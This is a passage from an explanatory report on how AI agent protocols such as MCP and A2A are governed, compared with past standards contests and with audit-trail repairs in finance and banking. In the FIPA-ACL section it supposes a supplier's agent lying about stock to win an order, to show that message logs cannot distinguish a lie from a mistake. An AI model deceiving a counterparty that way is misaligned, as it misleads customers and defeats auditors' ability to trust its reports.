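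A2A's move to the AAIF also changed less than MCP's did, because Google had already donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, the AAIF's parent. A2A's independence from Google depends more on that earlier donation and on who sits on the committee than on the move.

The auditor would have to persuade MCP's maintainers and A2A's committee separately to adopt an approval reference. If only MCP's maintainers accepted it, the office agent could include the reference in its calls to the laboratory's own tools, but would have no standard place for it in the message to the supplier.

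### What the AAIF can decide

Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the AAIF in December 2025, with support from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. These eight companies hold all the Platinum memberships, the highest tier. The Agentic AI Foundation charges members as follows:

| Membership | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, with all eight places taken | A guaranteed board seat |
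| Gold | $200,000 | Candidates for one elected board seat that all Gold members share |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Working groups and committee nominations |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | Participation without a vote or a board seat |

Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay between $5,000 and $20,000 more.

As of July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed David Nalley of AWS as chair and a treasurer from Google. It also listed people from OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Bloomberg, with Shopify's Zhong Wu representing the Gold members. OpenAI's representative was Cooper, the MCP core maintainer. The page listed nobody from Block, although Block's membership entitles it to a seat.

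A separate Technical Committee reviews projects that want to join. Each Platinum member appoints one person to it, and anyone may watch its meetings (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). The Agentic AI Foundation lists a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft.

The board controls the budget, strategic investments, member recruitment and project admission, but not what a project's specification contains. When Anthropic donated MCP, Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that projects would keep "full autonomy over their technical direction" and that "little changes" for MCP.

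This limits what the AAIF can do about audit. It has working groups on observability and traceability, on identity and trust, and on governance, risk and regulatory alignment. Members of any tier can take part, while Platinum and Gold members chair the groups. A group could design one audit record for both MCP and A2A and recommend it to the board. The board could not require either protocol's maintainers to adopt the record, but it could pay for the work, publicise it, or consider audit features when it admits new projects.

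### What Anthropic gave away

A company can publish a protocol under an open licence and still keep its name and its roadmap. A donation to a foundation is meant to change that. For MCP, control is now divided like this:

| Part of MCP | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Rules for using the name | LF Projects |
| Copyright in new contributions | Each contributor, who licenses the work for anyone to use |
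| Final technical decisions | Two lead maintainers, both at Anthropic |
| Daily work on the specification and SDKs | The same maintainers as before the donation |
| Products that use MCP | Their makers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft |

Anthropic also promised to keep investing in MCP and maintaining its core infrastructure. Such continuity is normal. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* tells applicants that the foundation handles infrastructure and visibility while "the project team keeps doing the work". This arrangement keeps experienced people on the protocol, but a new maintainer from another company has to catch up with colleagues who have worked on MCP since the start.

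A project can also remain linked to its donor's account for some time after it is donated. Anthropic gave Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions that agents load when needed, to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in October 2026. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* reports that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba each donated a project at the same time. The AAIF's project list still links Agent Skills to a repository under Anthropic's GitHub account.

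Control over products may matter more than control over the protocol's repositories. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which optional MCP features Claude and ChatGPT support, and server developers have little reason to build a feature that neither product supports. MCP Apps, the protocol's first official extension, lets tools show interactive screens inside a conversation. The two companies developed it together, and both companies' products supported it soon after its launch in January 2026. Nalley credits the AAIF's neutral governance for this. The episode also suggests that an audit extension could spread quickly if the same two companies wanted one.

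### How neutral is neutral governance?

In *Who Keeps It Open?*, a talk given in Mumbai in June 2026, the AAIF's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, argues that an open licence is not enough. He compares two open-source projects that began at Google. Android has no neutral foundation, so one company "holds the keys". Google gave Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, to a foundation, and even Google's competitor AWS now contributes to it. In Surtani's view, the neutral foundation was the only difference between the two.

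Surtani repeated the talk as a keynote in San Jose in October. McDaniel's *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026* reports that the AAIF had 305 members by then, and includes the line "Neutral governance makes open permanent." Surtani's main worry is that whoever controls how agents buy things could charge everyone else for access. According to the Mumbai slides, card networks take 2% to 3% of each sale, or more than $100 billion a year in the United States.

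Two examples cannot show that a foundation made the difference, because Android and Kubernetes also differ in their users, their competitors and how Google earns money from them. Surtani is also not neutral, having led open-source work at Block before Block co-founded the AAIF. Still, the argument holds for the danger of unilateral control, because Anthropic can no longer change MCP's governance or the rules for its name by itself. The open licence also lets others continue from the published text if they disagree with MCP's direction.

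Other observers see the foundation as a club for large companies. The day after the AAIF's launch, Cornejo (2025) started a thread on a W3C mailing list, *Re: Agentic AI Foundation*, in which one participant wrote that the foundation "looks like a pay for access model" and quoted the price of a Platinum seat. In October 2026 Juan Caballero, community manager at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, subtitled a report on the AAIF's European conference "The best of the big shill?"

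The complaint about fees is right about the AAIF's board, where a Platinum membership buys a say over spending and new projects. But a vote on MCP's specification can't be bought. People earn it through years of work on the protocol, which is easiest when an employer pays for that work. A small audit firm could more easily afford the AAIF's Silver fee than the salary of an engineer who spends most of the week on MCP.

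The AAIF's tests of neutrality do not establish who controls a project. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) describes the rules for reaching Growth, the AAIF's middle stage, which include code contributions from at least two organisations over six months. Because this test measures who does the work, a project could pass it while one company's employees still made the final decisions, as they do in MCP.

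### The STDIO dispute

The dispute that Zheng and colleagues cite showed companies what that final say means in practice. It concerned STDIO, the method an MCP host uses to start a server on the same computer. Researchers gave security warnings about STDIO, but MCP's maintainers defended its behaviour as intended.

The maintainers have a reasonable case. STDIO exists to start programs, and a host's developer knows better than they do which programs that host should be allowed to start. But leaving the problem to developers means every company has to discover and guard against the same danger, and some will not.

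Calling the behaviour intended also changed how critics could challenge it. McDaniel reports that Delimarsky told the October conference that MCP's maintainers aim to assess reports of critical security flaws in the SDKs within two days and fix the flaws within seven. A critic of intended behaviour has to seek a change to the specification instead, which requires a sponsor, a prototype and the core maintainers' approval. The lead maintainers can veto the change, and the AAIF's board cannot overrule them.

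A company that loses a dispute over MCP can protect its own product or start a rival version of the protocol. A rival version could not simply use the MCP name, would need support from the makers of popular hosts, and would give investigators another protocol to read.

Most companies will therefore choose their own protections, which makes later investigations harder. If an agent on an employee's computer starts the wrong program, the MCP version in the log will not show which protections the host had. An investigator would need the host's settings from that day. Missing audit records could create the same problem if MCP's maintainers decide that companies should handle them and each company devises its own solution.

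### What the formal standards bodies do

MCP and A2A depend on standards that other organisations write, especially for identity. The work divides roughly as follows:

| Body | Work relevant to agents | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | OAuth, workload identity, Web Bot Auth and the proposed AUDIT work | Individuals, without a membership fee |
| W3C | Trace identifiers, verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers | Member organisations, with some groups open to everyone |
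| OpenID Foundation | Login and approval standards, including CIBA | Companies, other organisations and individuals |
| NIST | The AI Agent Standards Initiative and guidance on agent identity | A US agency that consults industry |
| ITU-T | Workshops and a focus group on agentic AI | Governments, companies and researchers |
| ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC | Logging standards for AI systems | Experts from national standards bodies |

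In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than the number of groups would suggest. Two IETF groups, for example, have narrow, separate tasks. AIPREF is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may use their content for purposes such as training models, while Web Bot Auth works on identifying the programs that visit a site. AIPREF does not try to determine whether an AI system respected the publisher's wishes, so a publisher could state a preference, identify the visitor and still have no record of what the visitor did with the content.

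A group's name doesn't reliably show whether it works on agent protocols. The "ATP" in the name of the IETF's ATP group stands for Authenticated Transfer, though it could be mistaken for an agent protocol. The agenda for the group's November 2026 meeting covered data repositories and a type of web address, but not agent protocols.

NIST can bring companies together and recommend practices, as it has done for agent identity, but it cannot make a supplier follow them.

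The ITU-T, the standards arm of a United Nations agency, gives governments a more direct role. In April 2026, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #60* (2026) reported that member states had authorized the agency to create a public focus group on agentic AI. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but do not issue them. The agency also plans three workshops on digital identity for people and agents. The OpenID Foundation spoke at one in Geneva, according to its *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* (2026). An agreement at the ITU-T could influence governments that buy agents, even if the maintainers of MCP and A2A took no part.

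Chinese companies are already involved in the AAIF. Huawei and Lenovo joined as Gold members in February 2026, and Alibaba donated OpenSandbox, which isolates the code that agents run, in October. Identity may be harder to coordinate. *Asia Alive*, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's report on agent identity in China and Korea, acknowledges that most of the foundation's members come from Europe and North America. If Chinese suppliers settled on a different credential, a European laboratory's agent would need another credential conversion to deal with them, which could also lose the delegation chain.

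Each of these bodies can write a missing specification, but none of them can make the specifications work together in a real task. If the IETF finished a specification for a common audit record, MCP's maintainers and A2A's committee would each have to add it to their protocol, and the makers of hosts and SDKs would then have to support it.

### Who is missing?

No auditor, regulator or civil society group sits on the AAIF's board or Technical Committee. Technology companies hold every seat on both, except those held by Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, and by Block and Shopify, which focus on payments and online shops.

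Some public-interest organisations have joined at the lower Associate level, which lets them take part in technical work and propose working groups but not vote. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) announced 12 new Associate members in May. According to TechIntelPro, they include two universities, two national laboratories, the US Army and Consumer Reports, which tests products for American consumers.

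None of the Associates that TechIntelPro names regulates AI, and none of the Gold members that Nalley named in February is an audit firm. Both lists are selective, so the full membership may include an AI regulator or an audit firm. A regulator might prefer to stay out, because it could later have to judge whether a company's use of these protocols meets the law. It can influence the protocols from outside through guidance and standards, such as the EU's unfinished standard on logging.

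Outsiders can also take part in MCP without joining the AAIF, since its discussion groups are public and its proposal process is open to non-members. The harder problem is that companies building agents would pay for extra logging every day, while the benefit would go mostly to people in a later dispute, such as the customer with 900 gloves or the rejected job applicant. Most of those people don't know in advance that they will need the records, so they have no reason to spend months in a working group.

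The nearest substitute is the financial industry. JPMorgan Chase and American Express are Gold members, and banks already have to keep detailed records. These companies have the money and a legal reason to ask for better ones. But they mainly need to account for their own transactions, so they have less reason to ask for records that match another company's.

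## How did earlier contests between protocols end?

Earlier contests between protocols ended in different ways. TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet, beat a rival that most governments supported. In instant messaging, an open standard was available for years, but the largest services stopped connecting to outside services. Two 1990s languages for software agents never became general standards, and critics objected that no outsider could check whether an agent followed the languages' rules.

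### Why users gather on one protocol

A telephone is more useful when more people have one, which economists call a network effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled competition between companies in such markets. In their model, a customer will pay up to

```
r + v(y)
```

where `r` is what the product is worth to that customer on its own, and `v(y)` is the extra value of a network that the customer expects to have `y` users. Customers choose before they know how large each network will become.

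A simpler example shows how one network can take over. Two invented protocols, Red and Blue, do the same job, and companies choose between them one at a time. A company gets 10 points from the protocol whose design it prefers or 5 from the other, plus 1 point for each company already using its choice. A company that prefers Blue would then choose as follows:

| Companies on Red | Companies on Blue | Value of Red | Value of Blue | Choice |
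|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 10 + 6 = 16 | Blue |
| 12 | 6 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 10 + 6 = 16 | Red |
| 13 | 6 | 5 + 13 = 18 | 10 + 6 = 16 | Red |

Once Red is six companies ahead, every newcomer chooses it, including those that prefer Blue's design. Economists say the market has tipped. Red's existing users are its installed base, and Blue would need a much better design to overcome that advantage.

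Expectations can have the same effect before anyone has joined. Suppose each company expects 100 others to choose Blue and none to choose Red. Even a company that prefers Red would then get 105 points from Blue and only 10 from Red, so everyone chooses Blue and the expectation comes true. The opposite expectation would have made Red the winner. *The art of standards wars* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999) therefore advises companies to build an early lead and convince customers that they will win. A long list of partners, such as A2A's, can help convince customers even if few of the partners run agents.

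Katz and Shapiro also found that a company can sometimes earn more with a competitor than as a monopolist. Customers expect a monopolist to charge high prices and attract fewer users, so they value its network less. This may help explain why Anthropic and Google gave their protocols to a foundation, since giving up exclusive control makes it safer for others to join.

A market need not tip if users of different protocols can reach each other. A converter between Red and Blue would join the 12 companies on one and the 6 on the other into a network of 18, and each newcomer could choose the design it preferred. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters, together with the use of several systems at once, as one of four routes to compatibility. The other three are independent adoption of the same technology, negotiation in a standards body, and following a leader.

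A converter is also the easiest way for one company to achieve compatibility alone. In Katz and Shapiro's example, Honeywell wrote a program in the 1960s that let its computers run software made for IBM machines. A common standard needs everyone's agreement, and companies with large networks tend to refuse because compatibility helps their smaller rivals.

A converter between agent protocols can deliver an order for 900 gloves correctly without passing on the approval, which auditors need. Because the companies could already communicate, they would have little commercial reason to fix this.

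Companies can also reject a standard whose total benefits exceed its cost. Suppose a common record format costs €5 million to develop, adds €3 million to the companies' profits and saves their customers €4 million. The total benefit is €7 million, but the companies would lose €2 million. Katz and Shapiro show that this can happen even if the companies can pay each other to cooperate, because they do not receive their customers' savings.

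Not all economists think such failures are common. Margolis, for example, argues that ownership and contracts can resolve many supposed problems with network effects. The laboratory and its regular supplier could agree by contract to store the same order number. Contracts help less when an agent finds a new supplier through its Agent Card and places an order a minute later.

### OSI and TCP/IP

In 1977, representatives of the British computer industry proposed an international committee on network standards. The committee's project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), was meant to let computers from any maker exchange data. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how computer makers, telephone companies and governments came to support it. Even the US Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, accepted a 1985 recommendation to move to OSI.

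In 1988, the US Department of Commerce told federal agencies to buy OSI products starting in August 1990. Agencies kept using TCP/IP, and Bradner reports in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) that its use continued to grow. A federal panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (NIST, 1994). In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* (1995) removed the requirement, less than five years after it took effect.

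Russell blames much of OSI's failure on its open process. Anyone with an interest could take part, so competitors brought incompatible plans and some used delaying tactics. Telephone engineers wanted computers to set up a connection before sending data, while many computer scientists wanted each packet to travel independently. The committee included both designs, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

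TCP/IP was also cheaper. Developers could get working code for free, but they had to buy OSI's standards on paper, one copy at a time. In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) largely accepts Russell's history but gives more weight to TCP/IP's head start, because a larger network let its users reach more people.

Government support made a difference. US agencies paid researchers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983, the agency that funded the ARPANET, an early computer network, stopped supporting its old protocol, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. This requirement worked because the agency controlled the network and the code already existed, neither of which was true of the later order to buy OSI products.

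If agent protocols follow the same pattern, free code will spread before standards bodies finish their work, and a government purchasing rule will not reverse the result. The first part has happened, since developers download MCP's SDKs hundreds of millions of times a month while the IETF is still sorting through dozens of proposals about agents. The second is untested because MCP and A2A have not had to compete with a protocol that governments require.

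The EU's unfinished logging standard may be a partial test. Developers will probably have to buy the text and write their own software to follow it. Many more would keep the required records if a free SDK did so by default. The makers of popular hosts could also refuse connections that lack an audit identifier, much as the ARPANET's managers refused the old protocol.

The OSI case also suggests that a small group can develop a protocol faster than an open committee. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Crocker (2026) quotes a summary of Russell's later chapter, *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014). According to that summary, the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the US Defense Department.

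MCP fits this prediction, since its eight maintainers removed sessions in a single release. The removal burdened people outside the group, such as operators who had relied on the session identifier.

### Accountability came last

The internet's designers did little to support auditing. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists seven of their goals in order of importance. The first was to keep communication going when parts of the network failed, and the last was accountability, which meant tracking who used the network's resources. Clark explains that a military network in wartime needs to use whatever equipment is available, and the accounting can wait. A commercial network would have put the goals in nearly the opposite order.

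Security was not on the list. In comments added in 2013, Clark finds this omission odd and includes a newer list, from about 2008, that puts security first. Bellovin's *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* had already described attacks that worked even against correctly written software, including one in which a computer sends messages under another's address.

If agent protocols follow this history, they will spread before they become secure. The first version of MCP (2024-11-05) had no standard method of authorisation. Its maintainers added one in version 2025-03-26, but many developers did not use it. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* cites research by Astrix Security that found 53% of MCP servers relied on fixed credentials, such as API keys. It also reports that a flaw in one MCP software package exposed more than 437,000 installations to attack.

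Authorisation has gone better than the prediction implies, because MCP's maintainers added an authorisation method after only four months, when there were few installations to upgrade. A2A's designers included a place for accepted credentials in the Agent Card from the start. Audit records fit the older pattern much better, since both protocols still leave them optional two years after MCP's release, and every new installation without them makes a later requirement harder to introduce.

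### Instant messaging

XMPP, an open standard for instant messaging that the IETF published in 2004, works much like email. Each person has an account on one server, and the servers pass messages to each other, which is called federation. Google opened its messaging service, Google Talk, to federation in 2006. Google said in its documentation that people could choose a provider for its features, quality or price and still talk to anyone.

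In May 2013, Google began replacing Talk with a new service, Hangouts. EFF, a digital rights organisation, reported that Hangouts dropped federation. People with a Google account could still use other companies' chat programs but could no longer reach anyone on an outside server. Google did not warn them, and their outside contacts stopped appearing as available.

Google said new technical demands made the decision necessary. According to fippo's *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk* (2015), the old service still exchanged messages with some XMPP services almost two years later, though insecurely.

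XMPP remained an open standard throughout, but Google was free to stop connecting to other services. The economists Farrell and Klemperer argue that companies probably choose incompatibility too often, because dominant companies can earn more from it even when it is inefficient.

EU lawmakers later tried to restore connections between messaging services. BEREC (2023), a body of European telecoms regulators, found that many people used several messaging apps, yet a few companies still dominated the market. According to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*, Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act requires the largest services to connect their basic functions with any competitor that asks, free of charge. It took a long time to produce results:

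| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | Google began replacing Talk with Hangouts |
| March 2024 | The EU's duty to connect took effect for WhatsApp |
| November 2025 | WhatsApp connected to its first two outside services, BirdyChat and Haiket |
| May 2026 | BirdyChat opened to everyone in Europe |

Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) describes more than three years of work with the Commission and other messaging companies. Outside apps had to match WhatsApp's encryption, and WhatsApp's users had to opt in. Two months before the first connections opened, Euroconsumers complained in *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) that few services had connected even though the large companies formally complied.

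BirdyChat also remains far smaller than WhatsApp. It had 50,000 people on its waiting list, while about 40 million European WhatsApp users were due to see a banner about it, according to PPC Land's *BirdyChat opens to 50k waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe* (2026).

The prediction for agent protocols is that large companies will support open connections while they attract users and restrict them later. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, even though its closest competitor created the protocol, and has kept adding support. But Google federated for about seven years before it withdrew, and MCP is only two years old.

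A company could also withdraw without abandoning the protocol. The maker of a popular AI agent could allow connections only to approved partners while every message remained valid MCP. Similarly, the supplier could stop returning the laboratory's trace identifiers. The laboratory might not notice until it investigated an order, just as Google's users found out only when their contacts disappeared.

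A law like Article 7 would not automatically fix this, because it requires services to exchange messages but not records of who approved them. If lawmakers wanted connections between agents to support audits, they would have to include approvals and shared identifiers among the basic functions.

### KQML and FIPA-ACL

The 1990s agent languages came closer to today's problem because their designers wanted independently built agents to work together. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US defence research programme early in the decade. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, developed a similar language called FIPA-ACL. In simplified form, a FIPA-ACL message from the supplier might read:

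```
(inform
   :sender    supplier-agent
   :receiver  office-agent
   :ontology  lab-supplies
   :content   "in_stock(gloves, 900)")
```

The first word shows what kind of act the message is. Other messages might make a request or accept a proposal. The `ontology` field identifies an agreed vocabulary, which could specify that `gloves` means single gloves, not boxes of them. A2A has no required field for this.

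FIPA's designers defined each act by what the sender believed and intended. An agent could use `inform` to send a statement φ only under this condition, where *s* is the sender and *r* the receiver:

```
B_s φ  ∧  ¬B_s (Bif_r φ ∨ Uif_r φ)
```

`B_s φ` means that the sender believes φ. `Bif_r φ` means that the receiver already believes either φ or its opposite, and `Uif_r φ` means that the receiver leans one way without being sure. In words, the supplier's agent must believe that it has 900 gloves and must not think that the office agent already has a view about this. It must also intend the office agent to believe the statement.

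Suppose the warehouse has only 10 gloves. The supplier's agent followed the rule if it misread the stock database and believed its own statement, but broke the rule if it lied to win the order. The message is the same in both cases, so a complete message log would not show which happened.

Singh (1998) objected in *Agent Communication Languages* that an outside observer cannot check whether an agent complies with a rule about its mental states, because the observer cannot see inside the agent. This is a serious defect in a language for agents from different companies, which have good reason to keep their software secret. Singh also noted that in practice, agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, could not talk to each other.

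Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, made the objection precise. A language has a verifiable meaning if an independent observer can determine whether an agent conforms to it. Besides access to the agent's program, the observer needs a rule that connects the program's internal states to beliefs, such as "if this variable is 900, the agent believes that there are 900 gloves". FIPA provided no such rule. Even with such a rule, checking a program against a rich enough logic can be impossible in general.

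Today's agents make this harder. A programmer in the 1990s could at least have given an agent a list of its beliefs, but a language model has no such list, and developers have no agreed way to read its beliefs from its internal numbers.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An `inform` message would then commit the supplier to the truth of the statement, whatever its agent believed. An auditor with the message and the warehouse's stock record could show that the supplier had broken its commitment. This check requires a reliable stock record and does not distinguish a lie from a mistake. That difference would matter to a court investigating fraud, though it may not matter to a customer who wants the missing gloves.

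The mental definitions still helped agent designers, because they described when it made sense to send a message. They were less suitable as rules for outsiders to enforce. Neither language became a general standard for business, though poor verifiability was probably not the main reason. The web gave developers simpler ways to connect programs.

If Singh's objection is right, workable rules for agents will concern public acts. MCP and A2A mostly fit, because they define the form of messages without referring to agents' beliefs. But they do not define what a message commits its sender to, which is harder. For example, the supplier's agent can use A2A 1.0 to report a task as completed, but the protocol does not define what the supplier owes if the report is false.

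Payment protocols have gone further. In the first version of AP2, the mandate for absent buyers contained limits that a shop or auditor could compare with a purchase. It was called an "Intent Mandate", but this check doesn't require knowing anyone's private mental state.

Companies can apply the same method to their own policies:

| Rule about a private state | Rule that an outsider can check |
|---|---|
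| The agent orders only what the employee wants | The quantity does not exceed the limit in a signed grant |
| The agent reports stock figures honestly | Each figure matches the stock server's latest reply |
| The manager understands each large order | The approval screen showed the quantity, and the company kept a copy |

The checkable rules do not cover everything the company wants, but if the records exist, an auditor can tell whether someone broke them.

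### Where the comparison fails

People remember contests with dramatic endings, which are a poor sample of all contests, and someone who already knows the results can pick a few examples to support almost any rule. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* concludes from TCP/IP, the VHS video cassette and USB that the winner is usually the one that ships first. But Sony released Betamax about a year before VHS, and Betamax lost.

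Many contests also have no clear winner. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) points out that incompatible technologies often survive for a long time, even where economic theory suggests the market may tip toward one of them. Its cases include railway gauges, modems and instant messaging.

The causes can be disputed even in a well-documented case. Russell writes that internet engineers revolted in 1992 when their leaders recommended an OSI protocol, and attributes this to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who helped steer the IETF at the time, replies in *OSI* that the protocol had a reasonable chance and that engineers were angry because a board had chosen it before they finished comparing the candidates. Russell's account suggests that agent developers might reject a good audit format because of where it came from, while Crocker's suggests that they might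 accept it if they had a proper say.

MCP and A2A also do mostly different jobs, whereas TCP/IP and OSI were alternatives. In the example of Red and Blue, each company had to choose one protocol, but the office agent uses both MCP and A2A. MCP's larger installed base therefore does not hurt A2A the way Red's lead hurt Blue. It may even help A2A, since an agent with more tools can do more for other agents. MCP and A2A will become more like TCP/IP and OSI if MCP's planned features let companies use it for work they now do through A2A.

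Supporters of OSI and TCP/IP worked in rival organisations for well over a decade, while MCP and A2A came under one foundation 21 months after MCP's release. This earlier cooperation could make it easier to negotiate a common audit record.

Even if one agent protocol won, auditors might not get uniform records. USB-C won the contest for a common connector, but *MCP vs A2A in 2026* notes that two identical-looking ports can differ greatly in speed and supply anything from 5 to 240 watts. EU lawmakers eventually required a common way of charging.

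## How have other industries recovered records lost between systems?

Share orders, bank transfers and phone calls often pass through several companies' systems, as agents' tasks do. In each industry, the systems completed the trade, payment or call but lost information that investigators needed. Regulators pushed for fixes in all three industries. These took very different amounts of time and money, and each still has gaps.

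### Rebuilding the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. More than 300 stocks and funds fell by over 60%, and some shares that had cost $30 or more sold for a penny. To find out whether and when buyers had withdrawn, economists at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to rebuild the order books (the lists of outstanding offers to buy and sell) for thousands of stocks.

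The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reports that exchanges and brokers kept several audit trails with different formats and contents. The economists could link some of the data, but they could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. In the end, they spent nearly five months combining more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges that could supply order-book data. These records covered an estimated 90% of the day's activity.

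The futures regulator had an easier job. By early July, about two months after the crash, its staff had finished a second-by-second analysis of the main S&P 500 futures contract, which had a single order book. Fragmentation explains only part of the difference, because one contract is also much simpler to analyze than thousands of stocks.

Customers were also hard to trace. The audit trails identified the broker that handled an order but not the customer behind it, much as the supplier's log identifies the laboratory's API key but not employee 27. A separate system recorded customers' names, but only for completed trades, and it included the date of each trade but not the time. The same customer could also appear under different names at different brokers.

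Some gaps were permanent. If one broker reported sending an order to another but the second did not report receiving it, neither firm corrected the mismatch.

### How the Consolidated Audit Trail works

The SEC proposed Rule 613 twenty days after the crash and adopted it in July 2012. The rule required the stock exchanges and FINRA, a body that regulates brokers, to build one database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

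Under the original proposal, each order would have kept one identifier from start to finish, and every firm would have reported in the same format. The SEC dropped both requirements after firms raised concerns about the burden. The database links the firms' own identifiers instead, a method that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain". In a simplified example, a client orders 900 shares:

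| Reported by | Event | Identifier received | Identifier passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Takes the client's order and sends it to Broker B | None | `A-17` |
| Broker B | Receives the order and sends it to an exchange | `A-17` | `B-62` |
| Exchange | Completes the trade | `B-62` | None |

The database links the records that share `A-17` and those that share `B-62`, then gives all three records a common order number. If Broker B reports nothing, Broker A's record still shows where the order went.

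Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade. The database operator tells them about errors by noon, and they have until the third day to send corrections. Regulators receive the corrected and linked records on the sixth day, so they can use the system for audits but not to stop an order in progress.

Firms also have to synchronise their clocks to put events in order. *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that a November 2026 proposal would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by up to a second. Computers can trade many times in 50 milliseconds, so the links between records still matter.

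The database uses a code to follow one customer across several brokers. The broker converts the customer's social security number into an interim code, and a separate, secure part of the system converts that into the final code. The database never receives the social security number. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents at different brokers and end up with several codes.

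### What the audit trail cost

The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC in July 2024 that the system was fully in place, 14 years after the crash. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget was more than $248 million, although cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

Much of the overrun came from growth in trading. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database received 154 trillion in 2024. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million records, compared with $3.80 in the original estimate. These figures leave out what brokers spend preparing their reports. The SEC was still asking brokers about that spending in April 2026.

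Brokers also blame the system's governance. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, published by the brokers' trade association SIFMA, attributes "significant cost overruns" to flaws in funding and governance. The exchanges and FINRA make the decisions, while brokers have only an advisory role. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier funding arrangement in 2025. Under the funding rules that the SEC approved in March 2026, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fees, and the exchanges and FINRA pay the rest.

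The SEC now proposes to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that firms would still have to supply substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

### What the audit trail still misses

Privacy objections have already reduced what the database holds. The American Securities Association, which led the industry's opposition, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In January 2026 the SEC ended the requirement to collect customers' names, addresses and birth years. Investigators can still follow a customer's code, but they have to ask brokers for the name. Better Markets (2026) urged the SEC in June not to dismantle the system further.

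The database covers shares and options but not futures. In the 2010 crash, buyers disappeared from the futures market before the share market, so investigators of a similar crash would still need to combine records from two regulators. Exchanges and brokers also do not have to report certain spoken orders and quotes on trading floors until July 2030, and the operator may delete data after three years.

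There is also still no common format, so the operator has to convert reports from several, which SEC staff have found can make the data harder to process and interpret. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether firms should report in an existing industry format such as FIX, a protocol many of them already use for trading.

### Missing names in bank transfers

Banks lost customers' names because they split some international payments into two messages. The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009) gives the example of a customer in Brussels who pays a $10,500 invoice from someone with an account in London. The Brussels bank sends the payment details, including both names, directly to the London bank. It sends a separate message to a bank in New York to move the dollars, a transfer called a cover payment.

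Before November 2009, the message to New York was an ordinary interbank transfer, called an MT 202, which did not name the two customers. The New York bank, as the intermediary, could therefore move money for someone under US sanctions with no way to notice, even though both messages were correct and the London bank had the full details.

Some banks also removed names on purpose. Finextra's *BIS releases new cover payments guidelines* reports that Lloyds deleted customers' names and other details so that transfers would pass US banks' filters. This let through more than $350 million in transactions that those banks might otherwise have stopped.

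After the attacks of September 2001, regulators increasingly worried about such omissions. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out what information the messages should include and how banks should check it in *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009). That November, SWIFT, the network through which banks exchange these messages, introduced a new type, MT 202 COV. It had fields for the payer and the payee, so the New York bank could compare both names with its sanctions lists.

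The new message launched only 16 months after the Basel Committee's first draft, in July 2008. SWIFT could move quickly because it already ran a network the banks shared and only had to add a message type. Each bank had to adapt its own software and screen more names. But nobody had to build a central database, so there is no single budget to compare with the Consolidated Audit Trail's.

With this repair, the New York bank still depends on the Brussels bank to fill in the fields correctly. The New York bank can see whether the fields are empty, but it doesn't know the customers and cannot easily tell whether the names are right. A dishonest bank could also send a plain MT 202 to hide that it was moving a customer's money. A new field cannot prevent that, so rules and inspections are needed.

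### Signatures that disappear from phone calls

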